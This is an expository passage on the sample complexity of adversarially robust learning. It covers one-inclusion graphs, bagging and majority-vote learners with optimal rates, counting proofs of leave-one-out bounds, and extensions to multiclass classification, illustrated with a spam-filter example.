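To find a near-optimal learner, Montasser and colleagues adapted a tool from ordinary learning, the one-inclusion graph of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. In the original graph, each vertex is a labelling that some hypothesis can produce on the training inputs and the test input. An edge joins two labellings that differ on a single input. The learner gives each edge a direction, and when the training labels leave two possible labels for the test input, it predicts the one that the edge between the two labellings points to. The learner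 can always choose the directions so that at most d edges leave any vertex, which gives an expected error of at most d/n.

This fails under corruption because the graph depends on the test input. Two versions of the same message would produce different graphs, and the predictions might contradict each other. The global graph avoids this by including every possible dataset from the start. Its vertices are all the datasets of n labelled examples on which some hypothesis has zero robust error. An edge joins two datasets that share n − 1 examples if their remaining examples have opposite labels and a corrupted version in common.

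Suppose the learner has n − 1 training messages and receives "Claim your prize", which could again come from either the lottery spam or the school's raffle message. Adding either one to the training messages gives a dataset of size n. If H contains a robustly correct filter for each dataset, an edge joins the two. The learner predicts "spam" if the edge points to the dataset with the lottery message. When more originals are possible, it looks for a dataset that receives the edges from all the candidates with the opposite label, and predicts that dataset's label for the new message.

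The choice of directions determines how often the learner errs. Montasser and colleagues define the adversarial out-degree of a dataset as the number of examples with at least one outgoing edge. An example with several outgoing edges counts only once, because the adversary needs only one version that works. Suppose we draw n examples, set one aside at random, and train on the others. The learner can fail on the example set aside only if that example has an outgoing edge. So if no dataset of 100 examples has an adversarial out-degree above 5, the expected robust risk after training on 99 examples is at most 5%.

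The learner therefore chooses directions that make the largest adversarial out-degree as small as possible. With 2n − 1 examples, its worst-case expected robust risk in the realizable case is at most four times the lowest any learner can achieve with n. This result concerns how much data is necessary and doesn't provide a practical algorithm, since the graph is usually infinite.

### A dimension for robust learning

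The graph also leads to a dimension, written here as D, that depends on both H and ρ. It is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph on datasets of size n has no good choice of directions, in the sense that every choice leaves some dataset with an adversarial out-degree of at least n/3. A class is robustly learnable exactly when D is finite. In the realizable case, the number of examples needed is at least a constant times D/ε and at most a constant times

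(D/ε)·log²(D/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε

In the agnostic case, about D/ε² examples are enough, again up to logarithms.

D is hard to calculate directly, but other quantities bound it. The 2019 learner implies that D is at most d·d*, and robust ERM implies that D is at most the VC dimension of the robust losses, both up to logarithmic factors. Either bound can be much smaller than the other. For the class with private errors, for example, the robust losses have infinite VC dimension, while d·d* is at most 3.

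Montasser and colleagues also proposed a dimension that doesn't involve directions. It is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph gives every dataset at least one edge through each of its n examples. When ρ(x) = {x}, it equals the VC dimension. They conjectured that it also determines how many examples robust learning needs, and Hanneke and Shaeiri still listed this as an open problem in September 2026.

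In their 2022 paper, Montasser and colleagues also conjectured that D is at most a constant times d, whatever the corruption sets are. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this would lower the agnostic requirement from about 2 million examples to about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The factor d* arises because the thinning step needs about d* voters, and the compression bound counts the training examples used to build each one. No known lower bound required that factor. In 2019 Montasser and colleagues had hoped to make progress through the old open problem of whether every class of VC dimension d has an ordinary compression scheme of size proportional to d. But d·d* remained the best general rate until August 2026, when Montasser proved the 2022 conjecture without using compression.

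## Unlimited corruptions: majority votes that match ordinary learning

In August 2026, Montasser proved that the factor d* in the 2019 bound was unnecessary. For every class of VC dimension d and every corruption map ρ, a constant multiple of

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples is enough in the realizable case. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved the same bound independently, with a different algorithm, and published it in September. They also proved that a constant multiple of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples is enough in the agnostic case, where Montasser's bound has an extra factor of log² n. These are the rates of ordinary learning. No learner can improve on them for every ρ, because one possible map is ρ(x) = {x}, which turns robust learning into ordinary learning.

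In the agnostic case, the spam filter therefore needs 1,000 clean examples, ignoring constants, whether a message has 100 versions or infinitely many. The best earlier requirement grew with log k and was 4,600 for k = 100.

Both algorithms run robust ERM on many random parts of the training data and take a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main technical ideas emerged from a long exchange with two AI models, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5. Montasser used ChatGPT and Codex to help develop several of the ideas and proofs.

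### Why a vote can succeed where one hypothesis fails

The class with private errors, in which at most one filter misclassifies any given version of a message, shows how a majority vote can help. Suppose the class is built on 1,000 equally likely spam messages, of which the learner has seen ten. Robust ERM may return any filter that is right on all ten. In the worst case, it returns one that fails on the other 990, which gives a robust risk of 99%.

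Suppose the same robust ERM is run on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten messages. Every filter it returns fails on at least 990 of the 1,000 messages. But different subsets produce different filters, so their majority vote correctly classifies every version of all 1,000 messages.

The robust risk of a single filter and the quality of the vote differ only in the order of a maximum and an average. Let h_S be the hypothesis that robust ERM returns on a random sample S of n examples. The expected robust risk of a single hypothesis is

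E over (x, y) of E over S of [ max over z in ρ(x) of 1[h_S(z) ≠ y] ]

The adversary picks z after seeing h_S. Against a vote, it has to pick one z that works against many hypotheses at once, so the relevant quantity is

E over (x, y) of [ max over z in ρ(x) of Pr over S of (h_S(z) ≠ y) ]

In the example, where the 1,024 subsets replace random samples, the quantity is about 0.995 for a single hypothesis and at most 1/1,024 for the vote. In general, the expected robust risk of a single hypothesis may not shrink as n grows. Montasser proves that the quantity for the vote is at most about d/n, up to a logarithmic factor.

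The proof turns robust learning into ordinary learning. For each input x, let φ(x) be the version that the largest share of the hypotheses h_S misclassify (or one that comes arbitrarily close, if there is no largest share). This choice depends on how robust ERM behaves over all possible samples, not on the learner's particular sample, so φ is a fixed map. Predicting the label of x from φ(x) is therefore an ordinary learning problem with a class of VC dimension at most d. Robust ERM correctly classifies every version of every training input, including φ(x), so it is also an ordinary ERM for this problem, and the usual bound applies. The same argument fails for a single hypothesis because its worst versions depend on the hypothesis, so no map fixed in advance can select them.

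Montasser removes the log(n/d) factor in the usual bound for ERM by bounding the square of the share of hypotheses that err. This square is the probability that two hypotheses, trained on independent samples, both err on the same version. Its average is at most c·d/n for some constant c, by a result on ordinary learning that Montasser credits to a 2024 paper by Aden-Ali and others and to *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026), by Rawal and Zhivotovskiy. If the vote errs on some version, at least half of the hypotheses err on it, so the square is at least 1/4. By Markov's inequality, this happens for at most a fraction 4c·d/n of inputs.

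### Two ways to build the vote

Montasser's learner uses bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Montasser's version has four steps:

1. Draw a number t at random between n/4 and n − 1.
2. Draw t examples at random, with replacement, from the first t training examples. This is a bootstrap sample, and it usually contains some examples more than once and others not at all.
3. Run robust ERM on the bootstrap sample.
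4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 about d* + log(1/δ) times, up to a constant factor, and return the majority vote of the results.

We can analyse the vote through the examples that each bootstrap sample misses. If we draw n − 1 times from n examples, we miss any given example with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 1/e, or about 37%. A hypothesis can err on a version of that example only if its bootstrap sample missed the example. Removing the example from the training set can therefore raise the share of hypotheses that err on that version by a factor of at most e. This bounds the mistakes that the vote makes on examples left out of training.

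Hanneke and Shaeiri use what they call binomial bagging. It keeps each training example with probability 1/2, so the number of examples kept has a binomial distribution. In its exact form, the algorithm doesn't draw subsets at random but uses all of them:

1. For every subset A of the n training examples, run robust ERM on A and call the result h_A.
2. Label each test input z by the majority vote of the 2ⁿ hypotheses h_A.

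The exact form is far too slow to run on more than a few dozen examples, but its analysis uses only counting and Sauer's lemma.

### The proof that at most 60d examples go wrong

In a sample of n examples, a leave-one-out mistake occurs on example i if the vote built from the other n − 1 examples gets some version of x_i wrong. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that if some hypothesis in H has zero robust error on the sample, the number q of leave-one-out mistakes is at most 60d, whatever n and ρ are.

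For each of the q mistakes, we choose one version z_i in ρ(x_i) that the vote trained without example i gets wrong, and call it the witness. The rest of the argument uses only one fact about the corruption sets, which is that each witness belongs to one.

Half of the 2ⁿ subsets of the full sample omit example i, and the vote trained without example i is taken over the hypotheses from exactly these subsets. That vote is wrong at z_i, so at least half of these hypotheses, and therefore at least a quarter of all 2ⁿ, are wrong there. This holds for each of the q witnesses, so the hypothesis h_A is wrong on at least q/4 of them on average over the subsets A.

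Let g be the fraction of subsets whose hypotheses err on at least q/5 witnesses. These hypotheses err on at most q witnesses each, and the others on fewer than q/5, so

q/4 ≤ g·q + (1 − g)·q/5

Solving for g gives g ≥ 1/16.

**There are few error patterns.** Record the performance of each h_A on the q witnesses as a string of q bits, with a 1 for each error. Errors are just predictions compared with fixed labels, so the strings form a class of VC dimension at most d. By Sauer's lemma, there are at most M = (eq/d)^d different strings when q is larger than d. At least 2ⁿ/16 subsets produce a string with q/5 or more errors, so at least one such string comes from

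2ⁿ / (16M)

or more different subsets.

**A subset must omit every example its hypothesis misclassifies.** If A contains example i, robust ERM ensures that h_A correctly classifies every version of x_i, including z_i. So if a string marks r errors, every subset that produces it omits those r examples. Only 2^(n−r) subsets omit them all, which is at most 2^(n−q/5) because r is at least q/5.

**Compare the counts.** The same string comes from at least 2ⁿ/(16M) subsets and at most 2^(n−q/5), so

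2^(q/5) ≤ 16M ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d

At q = 60d, the left-hand side is 4,096^d and the right-hand side is about 16 × 163^d, which is smaller for every d ≥ 1, so the inequality fails. It also fails for every larger q, because the left-hand side grows exponentially with q and the right-hand side only as a power of q. Therefore q is less than 60d. If q is at most d, the bound already holds, and if d = 0, all hypotheses are the same and the vote makes no mistakes.

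Suppose d = 10 and there were 600 mistakes. At most 1.3 × 10²² strings would be possible, so at least one in every 2 × 10²³ subsets would produce the same string with at least 120 errors. But only one in every 10³⁶ subsets omits 120 given examples, so 600 mistakes are impossible.

Hanneke and Shaeiri also describe this argument in terms of information. If h_A errs on a witness, A must have omitted the corresponding example, so a hypothesis with many errors contains a lot of information about which random subset produced it. There are too few possible strings for it to contain that much information.

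In the example with 1,000 messages, robust ERM can return a filter that fails on many training messages only when the subset omits all of those messages, so no single bad filter can decide the vote. Many different bad filters could decide it together if they all failed on the same versions, but the VC dimension limits this.

### What the leave-one-out bound implies

As with the one-inclusion graph, the leave-one-out bound implies that the expected robust risk is at most 60d/n after training on n − 1 examples. For d = 10 this is 600/n, so about 6,000 examples guarantee an expected robust risk of at most 0.1. The constant 60 is larger than d = 10 requires because it has to work for every d. Solving the inequality for d = 10 alone, with the exact sum from Sauer's lemma, lowers 600 to about 330.

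The bound also implies the 2022 conjecture that D, the dimension for robust learning, is at most a constant times d. Each edge of the global one-inclusion graph joins two datasets that share n − 1 examples. We train the vote on those examples and point the edge to the dataset whose label for the disputed version matches the vote. Every example with an outgoing edge is then a leave-one-out mistake, so no dataset has an adversarial out-degree above 60d. By the definition of D, D is therefore at most 180d. Montasser was the first to prove the conjecture, using the corresponding bound for bootstrap samples.

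When ρ(x) = {x}, the same counting argument gives a short proof of the optimal rate for ordinary learning. It also works for votes with a threshold below one half. If the final predictor errs on an example only when at least a fraction τ of the hypotheses trained without that example err on it, the number of leave-one-out mistakes is at most a constant times (d/τ)·log(2/τ). Setting τ = 1/p gives the bound for proper learners in terms of the projection number p. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) has since applied bagging to learning from chains of intermediate reasoning steps.

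The result also simplifies work on an easier problem, learning with tolerance, in which the adversary can move an input by a distance r, but the learner only has to match the best hypothesis against an adversary that can move it by (1 + γ)r. Montasser quotes a 2025 bound for this problem that multiplies d by about p·log(1 + 1/γ), where p is now the number of input dimensions. For colour images of 32 × 32 pixels and γ = 1, that factor is about 2,100. The new rate does not contain this factor, even with no tolerance.

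### From an average to a guarantee

A learner with a small expected risk can still do very badly on an occasional training sample. By Markov's inequality, an expected risk of 0.005 guarantees a risk of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, but achieving it takes 20 times as many examples as achieving an expected risk of 0.1. Gao and Qian (2026), in *A Minimax Optimal Leave One Out Bound for Bounded Losses*, recount that Aden-Ali and others used the original one-inclusion graph to construct learners that have the best possible expected error, but whose chance of a large error is about as high as Markov's inequality allows.

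Both 2026 papers solve this problem with a technique that Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy introduced in 2023. Instead of one vote, the learner builds a vote from the first t training examples for every t from n/4 to n − 1, and combines them all. The proof tests the vote built from the first t examples on example t + 1, and calculates the chance of an error in two ways:

- Given the first t examples in order, the next one is a fresh example. The chance of an error is the robust risk of the vote.
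- Given the first t + 1 examples without their order, each is equally likely to be the last. The chance of an error is the number of leave-one-out mistakes divided by t + 1, which is at most 60d/(t + 1).

Adding up 60d/(t + 1) over all values of t gives at most 60d·ln 4, or about 83d, expected errors in 3n/4 tests. Because each test's result is between 0 and 1, concentration inequalities for sequences of dependent variables show that the actual total is unlikely to be far from either calculated value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average robust risk of the votes is therefore at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n. The robust risk of a majority vote over these votes is at most twice that average.

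The constants from Montasser's version of this step and the 60d bound give a sample size of about 50,000 for d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. That is 500 times the yardstick of 100 for ordinary realizable learning, so the constant in "no more data, up to a constant factor" is large. Most of it probably comes from the proof, which uses loose bounds at nearly every step, but no one has shown how small it can be.

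### The agnostic case: learning where to draw the line

When no hypothesis is perfect, a majority vote can have twice the robust risk of the mixture it comes from. This increase is too large for a learner that must come within ε of the best hypothesis.

Montasser avoids the problem with the agnostic method from the 2019 paper, now with bagging as the weak learner. The excess risk is at most a constant times

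√( (d·log² n + log(1/δ)) / n )

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this takes about 140,000 examples instead of 1,000, leaving out constants and the δ term.

Hanneke and Shaeiri remove the logarithms by keeping the vote's score, the share of hypotheses that label z positive, and learning how high it must be before the answer is "positive". Their learner divides the n examples into three blocks of k examples:

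1. For every t from k to 2k − 1, compute the score from all subsets of the first t examples. Average these k scores to get g(z).
2. On the last block, find the threshold u for which the rule "positive if g(z) ≥ u" makes the fewest robust errors.
3. Return this rule.

The realizable proof relied on robust ERM always being right on the examples it keeps. In the agnostic case it may be wrong on some of them, so the new proof compares its errors on kept and omitted examples. Let r be the number of robust errors the best hypothesis makes on the sample. For each example i, let z_i be the version of x_i that fools the largest share of the hypotheses trained without that example, and let p_i be that share. The proof then takes a random subset A.

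- On the kept examples, h_A makes at most as many robust errors as the best hypothesis does, because it minimises that number. Since A contains each example with probability 1/2, the expected number is at most r/2.
- On the omitted examples, h_A is wrong at z_i with probability p_i. The expected number of these errors is half the sum of the p_i.
- The difference between the errors at omitted and kept witnesses is a sum with random signs, +1 for each omitted example and −1 for each kept one. These signs are fair coin tosses, so Rademacher complexity applies, and the expected difference is at most C√(dn) for some constant C.

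Together these give

Σ p_i ≤ r + 2C√(dn)

The coefficient of r is 1, so the bound does not double r. But the remainder grows with n, which is a problem when r is small. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore ignore the first α of each loss, where α is a small number. If s examples have a loss above α, their total loss after this deduction is at most r + 2C√(ds) − αs, which is at most r + C²d/α for every s.

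Some threshold does at least as well as a randomised rule that follows the score, so using a threshold removes the factor of two. One fixed rule was enough for the same reason when the learner knew the distribution. Only the highest score of any version matters for a legitimate message, and only the lowest for spam, so each example reduces to a single number and the thresholds form a class of VC dimension 1. The learner therefore needs few examples to find a good threshold. The last step of the proof comes from a 2026 paper by Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy on ordinary agnostic learning.

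Ignoring the first α of each loss multiplies the final bound by about 1 + 10α. The proof chooses the best α at the end, and the learner never needs to know it. If R* is the lowest robust risk in H, the learner's excess over R* is at most a constant times

√( R*·(d + log(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + log(1/δ)) / n

This covers both cases. When R* = 0, only the faster realizable rate remains. If the best filter has a robust risk of 0.08 and d = 10, reaching an excess risk of 0.1 takes about 240 examples instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and the δ term.

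In November 2026, Gao and Qian proved a bound of the same form for finite lists of real-valued predictors, also with coefficient 1 on the best predictor's loss. Their bound is for prediction without an adversary, so it doesn't settle whether a robust counterpart exists.

### The number of calls to robust ERM

The number of examples needed no longer depends on the dual VC dimension d*, but the amount of computation still does. With only 100 training examples, exact binomial bagging needs about 10³⁰ calls to robust ERM. A random selection of subsets is enough, provided that its score is close to the exact score at every version simultaneously. As in the last step of the 2019 learner, this follows from uniform convergence for the dual class. About (d* + log(1/η))/τ² subsets are enough to bring the score within τ of the exact score at every version, with probability 1 − η.

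The approximate vote can still differ from the exact one where the exact vote is nearly tied, so both papers count near-ties as mistakes. The leave-one-out bound still holds with a larger constant, since a version causes a mistake only if a fixed share of the hypotheses misclassify it. Montasser's learner draws a random prefix for each call, so it makes only about d* + log(1/δ) calls in total. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner makes about d* + log(n/δ) calls for each of its 3n/4 prefixes.

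In the agnostic case, Montasser's learner makes about d*·(log n + log(1/δ)) calls. Hanneke and Shaeiri work out the approximation only for the realizable case, so their algorithm with the optimal agnostic rate uses every subset.

Ordinary learning needs far fewer calls. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy prove that a learner can split its data into three equal blocks, run ERM on each, and achieve the optimal realizable rate with a vote of three. For d = 10, ε = 0.1 and the largest possible d*, the requirements before constants and logarithms, and without the δ term, are:

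| Realizable learner | Examples | Calls to ERM or robust ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, vote of three | d/ε = 100 | 3 |
| Robust, 2019 boosting | d·d*/ε = 204,700 | about n^d |
| Robust, bagging | d/ε = 100 | about d* = 2,047 |

The calls in bagging don't depend on each other, so a designer with enough computers can make them all at once, while boosting has to make its choices one after another.

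### Why some classes need d* calls

Montasser also proves that the dependence on d* is unavoidable for learners that know H only through the hypotheses that robust ERM returns. For any d, any number of examples and any such learner limited to d* − 1 calls, some class with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 and some realizable distribution give the learner a robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. With d = 10, 2,046 calls can be too few even if the learner has a billion examples.

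In these classes, for every group of at most 2^d − 1 hypotheses and for either label, there is a version that fools exactly that group. For d = 1, each group contains at most one hypothesis, and d* = 3. Suppose the learner makes two calls and gets h₁ and h₂. One version, a, comes from a positive input and fools only h₁. Another, b, comes from a negative input and fools only h₂:

| Version | True label | h₁ | h₂ | Every other hypothesis |
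|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | + | − | + | + |
| b | − | − | + | − |

Each hypothesis gives the same answer on a as on b, so the learner cannot use them to tell whether a or b is positive. The construction repeats this pattern in a huge number of separate blocks, shuffled at random, so that the test input almost always comes from a block the learner has never seen. Any rule for combining h₁ and h₂ is then wrong about half the time. With a third hypothesis, the answers become (−, +, +) on a and (−, +, −) on b, and the majority is right on both.

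For larger d, the learner can split any d* − 1 hypotheses into two groups of 2^d − 1. Only the first group misclassifies one version, and only the second group misclassifies another version with the opposite label, so again every hypothesis gives the same answer on both. With d* different hypotheses, at most 2^d − 1 of them can misclassify any one version. This is less than half, so a majority vote is always right.

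One of the hypotheses that the learner hasn't seen has zero robust risk. More data doesn't reveal it, because Montasser makes the class so large that many bad hypotheses also fit the training sample by chance. Robust ERM may return any of these, and is very unlikely to return the one with zero robust risk.

This lower bound doesn't apply to a learner that has a full description of H. The global one-inclusion graph, for example, makes no calls to robust ERM, though it is usually infinite. And d* is often much smaller than its maximum. For linear classifiers with d = 10, d* is also 10, so bagging needs a number of calls proportional to 10 rather than 2,047.

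Bagging is efficient only if each call to robust ERM is, and neither paper shows how to compute robust ERM. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) gives an algorithm that learns robust classifiers in the agnostic case when inputs follow a normal distribution in p dimensions. It provably takes about p^(K²/ε⁴) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, where K bounds the probability that an input falls near a classifier's decision boundary. For fixed K and ε, this is polynomial in p, but for K = 1 and ε = 0.1 the exponent is 10,000.

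### What the rate leaves open for a particular corruption map

The new bounds hold for every ρ, but for a particular class and map the learner may need far fewer examples. When d is infinite, the bounds give no guarantee, even for problems that a learner can solve with a few examples. The dimension D covers those problems too, but it is hard to calculate.

The robust shattering dimension from the 2019 paper is easier to check. It is the largest j for which there are points z₁, …, z_j that satisfy two conditions. The adversary can reach each point from two different inputs, one paired with each label. For every combination of labels, some predictor in H gives each point its label and gives the same label to all versions of the input paired with it. Every learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to this dimension. Montasser and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that the dimension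 can stay bounded while D grows without limit. If so, it can't be the right measure either.

The bounds also compare the learner only with the best hypothesis in H against the same adversary. If corruption raises the lowest risk achievable in H from 0.01 to 0.08, a learner that reaches 0.09 meets the theorem's guarantee, and more data will not bring it below 0.08 unless it can do better than every hypothesis in H. The theorem does not compare robust and ordinary learning on the same distribution. An easy distribution may need very few examples for ordinary learning and many more for robust learning, so experiments where robust training needs extra data do not contradict the theorem.

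## More than two labels

The bounds for majority votes apply to two labels, but many classifiers use more. A mail filter may sort messages into legitimate mail, spam and phishing (messages meant to steal passwords), and an image classifier may have 1,000 labels. The game barely changes, since the learner's loss for any wrong label is still 1. But the VC dimension is defined only for two labels, so the bounds need a different measure.

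### Two ways to extend the VC dimension

B. K. Natarajan proposed two replacements in 1989. The graph dimension, d_G, depends only on where a hypothesis is right or wrong. The class G-shatters a set if each point can be given a reference label so that, for every subset, some hypothesis matches the reference labels on that subset and nowhere else in the set. The Natarajan dimension, d_N, uses two different reference labels for each point. For every subset, some hypothesis must give the first label to the points in the subset and the second label to the others. Each dimension is the size of the largest set that meets its condition.

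The two can differ as soon as there are three labels. Suppose H contains four filters, which label two messages as follows:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Answers "legitimate" on |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | legitimate | legitimate | both |
| h₂ | spam | legitimate | x₂ only |
| h₃ | legitimate | spam | x₁ only |
| h₄ | phishing | phishing | neither |

With "legitimate" as the reference label for both messages, all four subsets occur, so d_G = 2. But d_N = 1, because Natarajan's condition on both messages would require the four filters to use only two labels on x₁, and they use three. If h₄ labelled both messages "spam", d_N would also be 2.

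With two labels, d_N and d_G both equal the VC dimension, because each example has only one wrong label. In general, d_N is at most d_G. *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2013) gives a bound in terms of each dimension for ordinary agnostic learning. Every learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to d_N/ε², and every ERM succeeds with a number proportional to d_G/ε², leaving out the δ term.

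### Right or wrong at the j-th corruption

For corrupted inputs, we again number the versions of each input from 1 to k, and record only whether a hypothesis is right or wrong on the j-th version. This turns the multi-label class into k classes of 0–1 losses, one for each j, and each has VC dimension at most d_G.

To prove this, suppose that the losses at position j shatter m labelled examples. For every subset of the examples, some hypothesis is then right at the j-th version of exactly those examples. The m versions must be different points. If two examples shared a j-th version, no hypothesis could be right on exactly one of them if their labels matched, or on both if their labels differed. We can therefore use each example's label as the reference label for its j-th version. The same hypotheses then G-shatter these m points, so m is at most d_G.

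The Rademacher argument for mixtures depends on H only through the losses at each position, so it still works with d_G in place of d. This gives the multi-label bound of Attias and colleagues, about k·d_G/ε² examples up to logarithmic factors. The counting argument for single hypotheses also depends only on errors, so robust ERM needs about d_G·ln(k)/ε² examples.

The number of labels doesn't appear in either bound, but it can affect d_G. Daniely and colleagues quote a 1995 result by Ben-David and others:

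d_G ≤ 4.67 · log₂(number of labels) · d_N

For d_N = 10, k = 100 and ε = 0.1, the requirements before constants and other logarithms are at most:

| Labels | Largest d_G | Mixtures, k·d_G/ε² | Robust ERM, d_G·ln(k)/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100,000 | 4,600 |
| 10 | 155 | 1.55 million | 71,000 |
| 1,000 | 465 | 4.65 million | 214,000 |

Going from 10 labels to 1,000 only triples the requirement. Much of the increase from two labels to ten may come from the constant 4.67, since for two labels the formula allows a d_G as high as 46, while the true value is 10.

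The only change to the game algorithm is the loss that the ERM oracle minimises. The oracle must now find the hypothesis with the least total weight on versions it gives any wrong label. The algorithm then raises the weights of those versions as before. The regret bound doesn't depend on which wrong label a hypothesis gives, so 4 ln k/ε² rounds are still enough.

A designer who needs a single fixed classifier can replace the mixture with a plurality vote, which returns the label with the most weight. The vote can err only if hypotheses with at least half the weight are wrong, so its robust risk is still at most twice the mixture's. With many labels, it may do much better. If the correct label has 40% of the weight and two others have 30% each, the vote is right even though most of the weight is on wrong answers.

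### Dimensions of the robust losses

*On Robust Multiclass Learnability* (Xu and Liu, 2022) studies proper learners when the number of labels is finite. It extends the 2019 impossibility result by constructing a class with d_G = 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly. It then defines dimensions that account for the corruption sets.

The adversarial graph dimension again uses one reference label per input. For every subset of the inputs, some hypothesis must predict the reference label on all versions of each input in the subset, and a different label on at least one version of every other input. In the agnostic case, robust ERM needs a number of examples proportional to this dimension divided by ε². When k is finite, the dimension is at most of order d_G·log k, by the counting argument.

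The adversarial Natarajan dimension is stricter, because a hypothesis must give all versions of an input the first reference label, or all of them the second. A proper learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to this dimension.

For linear classifiers without an offset, which compute a score for each label and choose the label with the highest score, corruptions of bounded size hardly change either dimension. Such a classifier gives the same label to an input x and to 10x, so we can scale the inputs up until the corruptions are too small to cross a decision boundary. With p features and K labels, Xu and Liu find that the adversarial Natarajan dimension equals the ordinary one, which lies between (p − 1)(K − 1) and pK. For images with 3,072 colour values and ten labels, that is between 27,639 and 30,720. The adversarial graph dimension is larger by at most a logarithmic factor.

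For other classes the two can be infinitely far apart, even with finitely many labels. In Xu and Liu's example, every input has one special version, and the hypotheses differ only in which special versions they get wrong. No two hypotheses can give all versions of an input two different labels, so the adversarial Natarajan dimension is 0. Xu and Liu's proof that no proper learner succeeds has a gap, because the class as they define it includes a hypothesis that gets every special version right, and a learner that always returns this hypothesis never makes an avoidable error. Their conclusion does hold for a smaller class, formed by dividing the inputs into larger and larger groups and keeping only the hypotheses that fail on exactly a third of each group, as in the class with private errors. An improper learner can still solve this problem without any data, by giving each special version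 the same label as the input's other versions.

### Plurality votes and the 2026 bounds

Montasser (2026) and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) state their results only for two labels, but most of Hanneke and Shaeiri's counting proof doesn't depend on the number of labels. The short extension below is in neither paper.

Run binomial bagging with a plurality vote in place of the majority vote, and suppose that some hypothesis in H has zero robust error on the sample. Two steps of the proof could depend on the number of labels, and both still hold:

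- If the vote trained without example i is wrong at the witness z_i, at least half of the hypotheses in that vote are wrong there.
- The patterns of errors on the witnesses form a class of VC dimension at most d_G, by the shattering proof above. Sauer's lemma therefore limits the number of patterns as before.

The rest of the count is unchanged, and the number of leave-one-out mistakes is at most 60·d_G, whatever the corruption sets are. Combining the votes from different prefixes also works as before. In the realizable case, a constant multiple of

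(d_G + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples is therefore enough. For d_N = 10 and ε = 0.1, d_G/ε is at most about 1,550 with ten labels and 4,650 with 1,000 labels.

The number of calls to robust ERM may be a bigger problem. It is now proportional to the dual VC dimension of the right-or-wrong patterns, which can be as large as 2^(d_G+1) − 1. For d_G = 155, that maximum would require more calls than any computer could make.

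In the agnostic case, Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof doesn't extend directly because it replaces a randomised rule with a threshold on a single score. With three labels, a fixed rule can be strictly worse than a randomised one, as in the problem with a known distribution. Montasser's agnostic method should extend, since it only boosts a realizable learner until more than half of the combined predictors are correct on every version of the chosen examples. It would then need d_G/ε² examples, with extra logarithmic factors.

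A bagged vote can't do better than d_G in general if the ERM may break ties in the worst way. Daniely and colleagues prove that for every class with d_N of at least 2, some ERM needs at least a constant times d_G/ε examples, even without corruption. When this ERM is given a sample from a G-shattered set, it returns a hypothesis that matches the reference labels on the sample and nowhere else in the set. Bagging doesn't help because every voter is wrong on every unseen point of the set.

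### Infinitely many labels

When the set of labels is infinite, d_G can be infinite even for a class that is easy to learn. Daniely and colleagues give an example in which each hypothesis f_A is defined by a set A of inputs that is either finite or leaves out only finitely many inputs. f_A labels every input in A "A" and every other input "∗". If the reference label is "∗" for every input, f_A is wrong exactly on A, so every finite set of inputs is G-shattered and d_G is infinite. But d_N is only 1, because any label other than "∗" identifies the hypothesis.

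A sensible ERM returns f_A if the label "A" appears in the sample, and otherwise returns the hypothesis that outputs "∗" everywhere. In the realizable case, it can fail only if more than a fraction ε of inputs have the label "A" and none of them is in the sample. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 30 examples are enough. The calculation is the same for any corruption sets, because one example labelled "A" still identifies the correct hypothesis. A bad ERM whose sample contains only the label "∗" can choose A to be everything outside the sample, which makes it wrong on every unseen input whose true label is "∗".

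The sensible ERM works because it uses few labels. Daniely and colleagues prove that in ordinary learning, if an ERM predicts only labels from its sample, the number of examples it needs depends on d_N and logarithmic factors, however many labels exist. The counting proof for bagging gives a similar result under corruption, although neither 2026 paper includes it. If robust ERM uses only labels from its sample and perhaps one default label, a lemma of Natarajan's shows that the voters can label the q witnesses in at most q^d_N·(n + 1)^(2·d_N) ways. Replacing Sauer's bound with this one gives at most order d_N·log n leave-one-out mistakes, even if d_G is infinite.

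Some classes have no ERM that needs only about d_N/ε examples in the realizable case, although Daniely and colleagues conjectured that every class has one. Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues (2022) disproved the conjecture in *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability*. They showed that the DS dimension, named after Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, determines whether a class is learnable and can be arbitrarily far above d_N.

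The DS dimension is the largest n for which H can produce, on some n points, a non-empty finite set of labellings such that, for every labelling in the set and each of the n points, the set also contains a labelling that differs only at that point. With two labels, the set must contain all 2ⁿ labellings, so the DS dimension equals the VC dimension.

For ordinary learning, the realizable rate is now known. Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, proves that (d_DS + log(1/δ))/ε examples are necessary and sufficient, up to a constant factor, where d_DS is the DS dimension. The best earlier upper bound in terms of d_DS alone grew as its power 1.5. The new constant is small enough to be useful. For d_DS = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 1,320 examples are enough, even with infinitely many labels. In the agnostic case both dimensions matter. *Sample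 Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) and Pabbaraju's result together give

d_DS/ε + (d_N + log(1/δ))/ε²

up to logarithmic factors, so for small ε the Natarajan dimension dominates.

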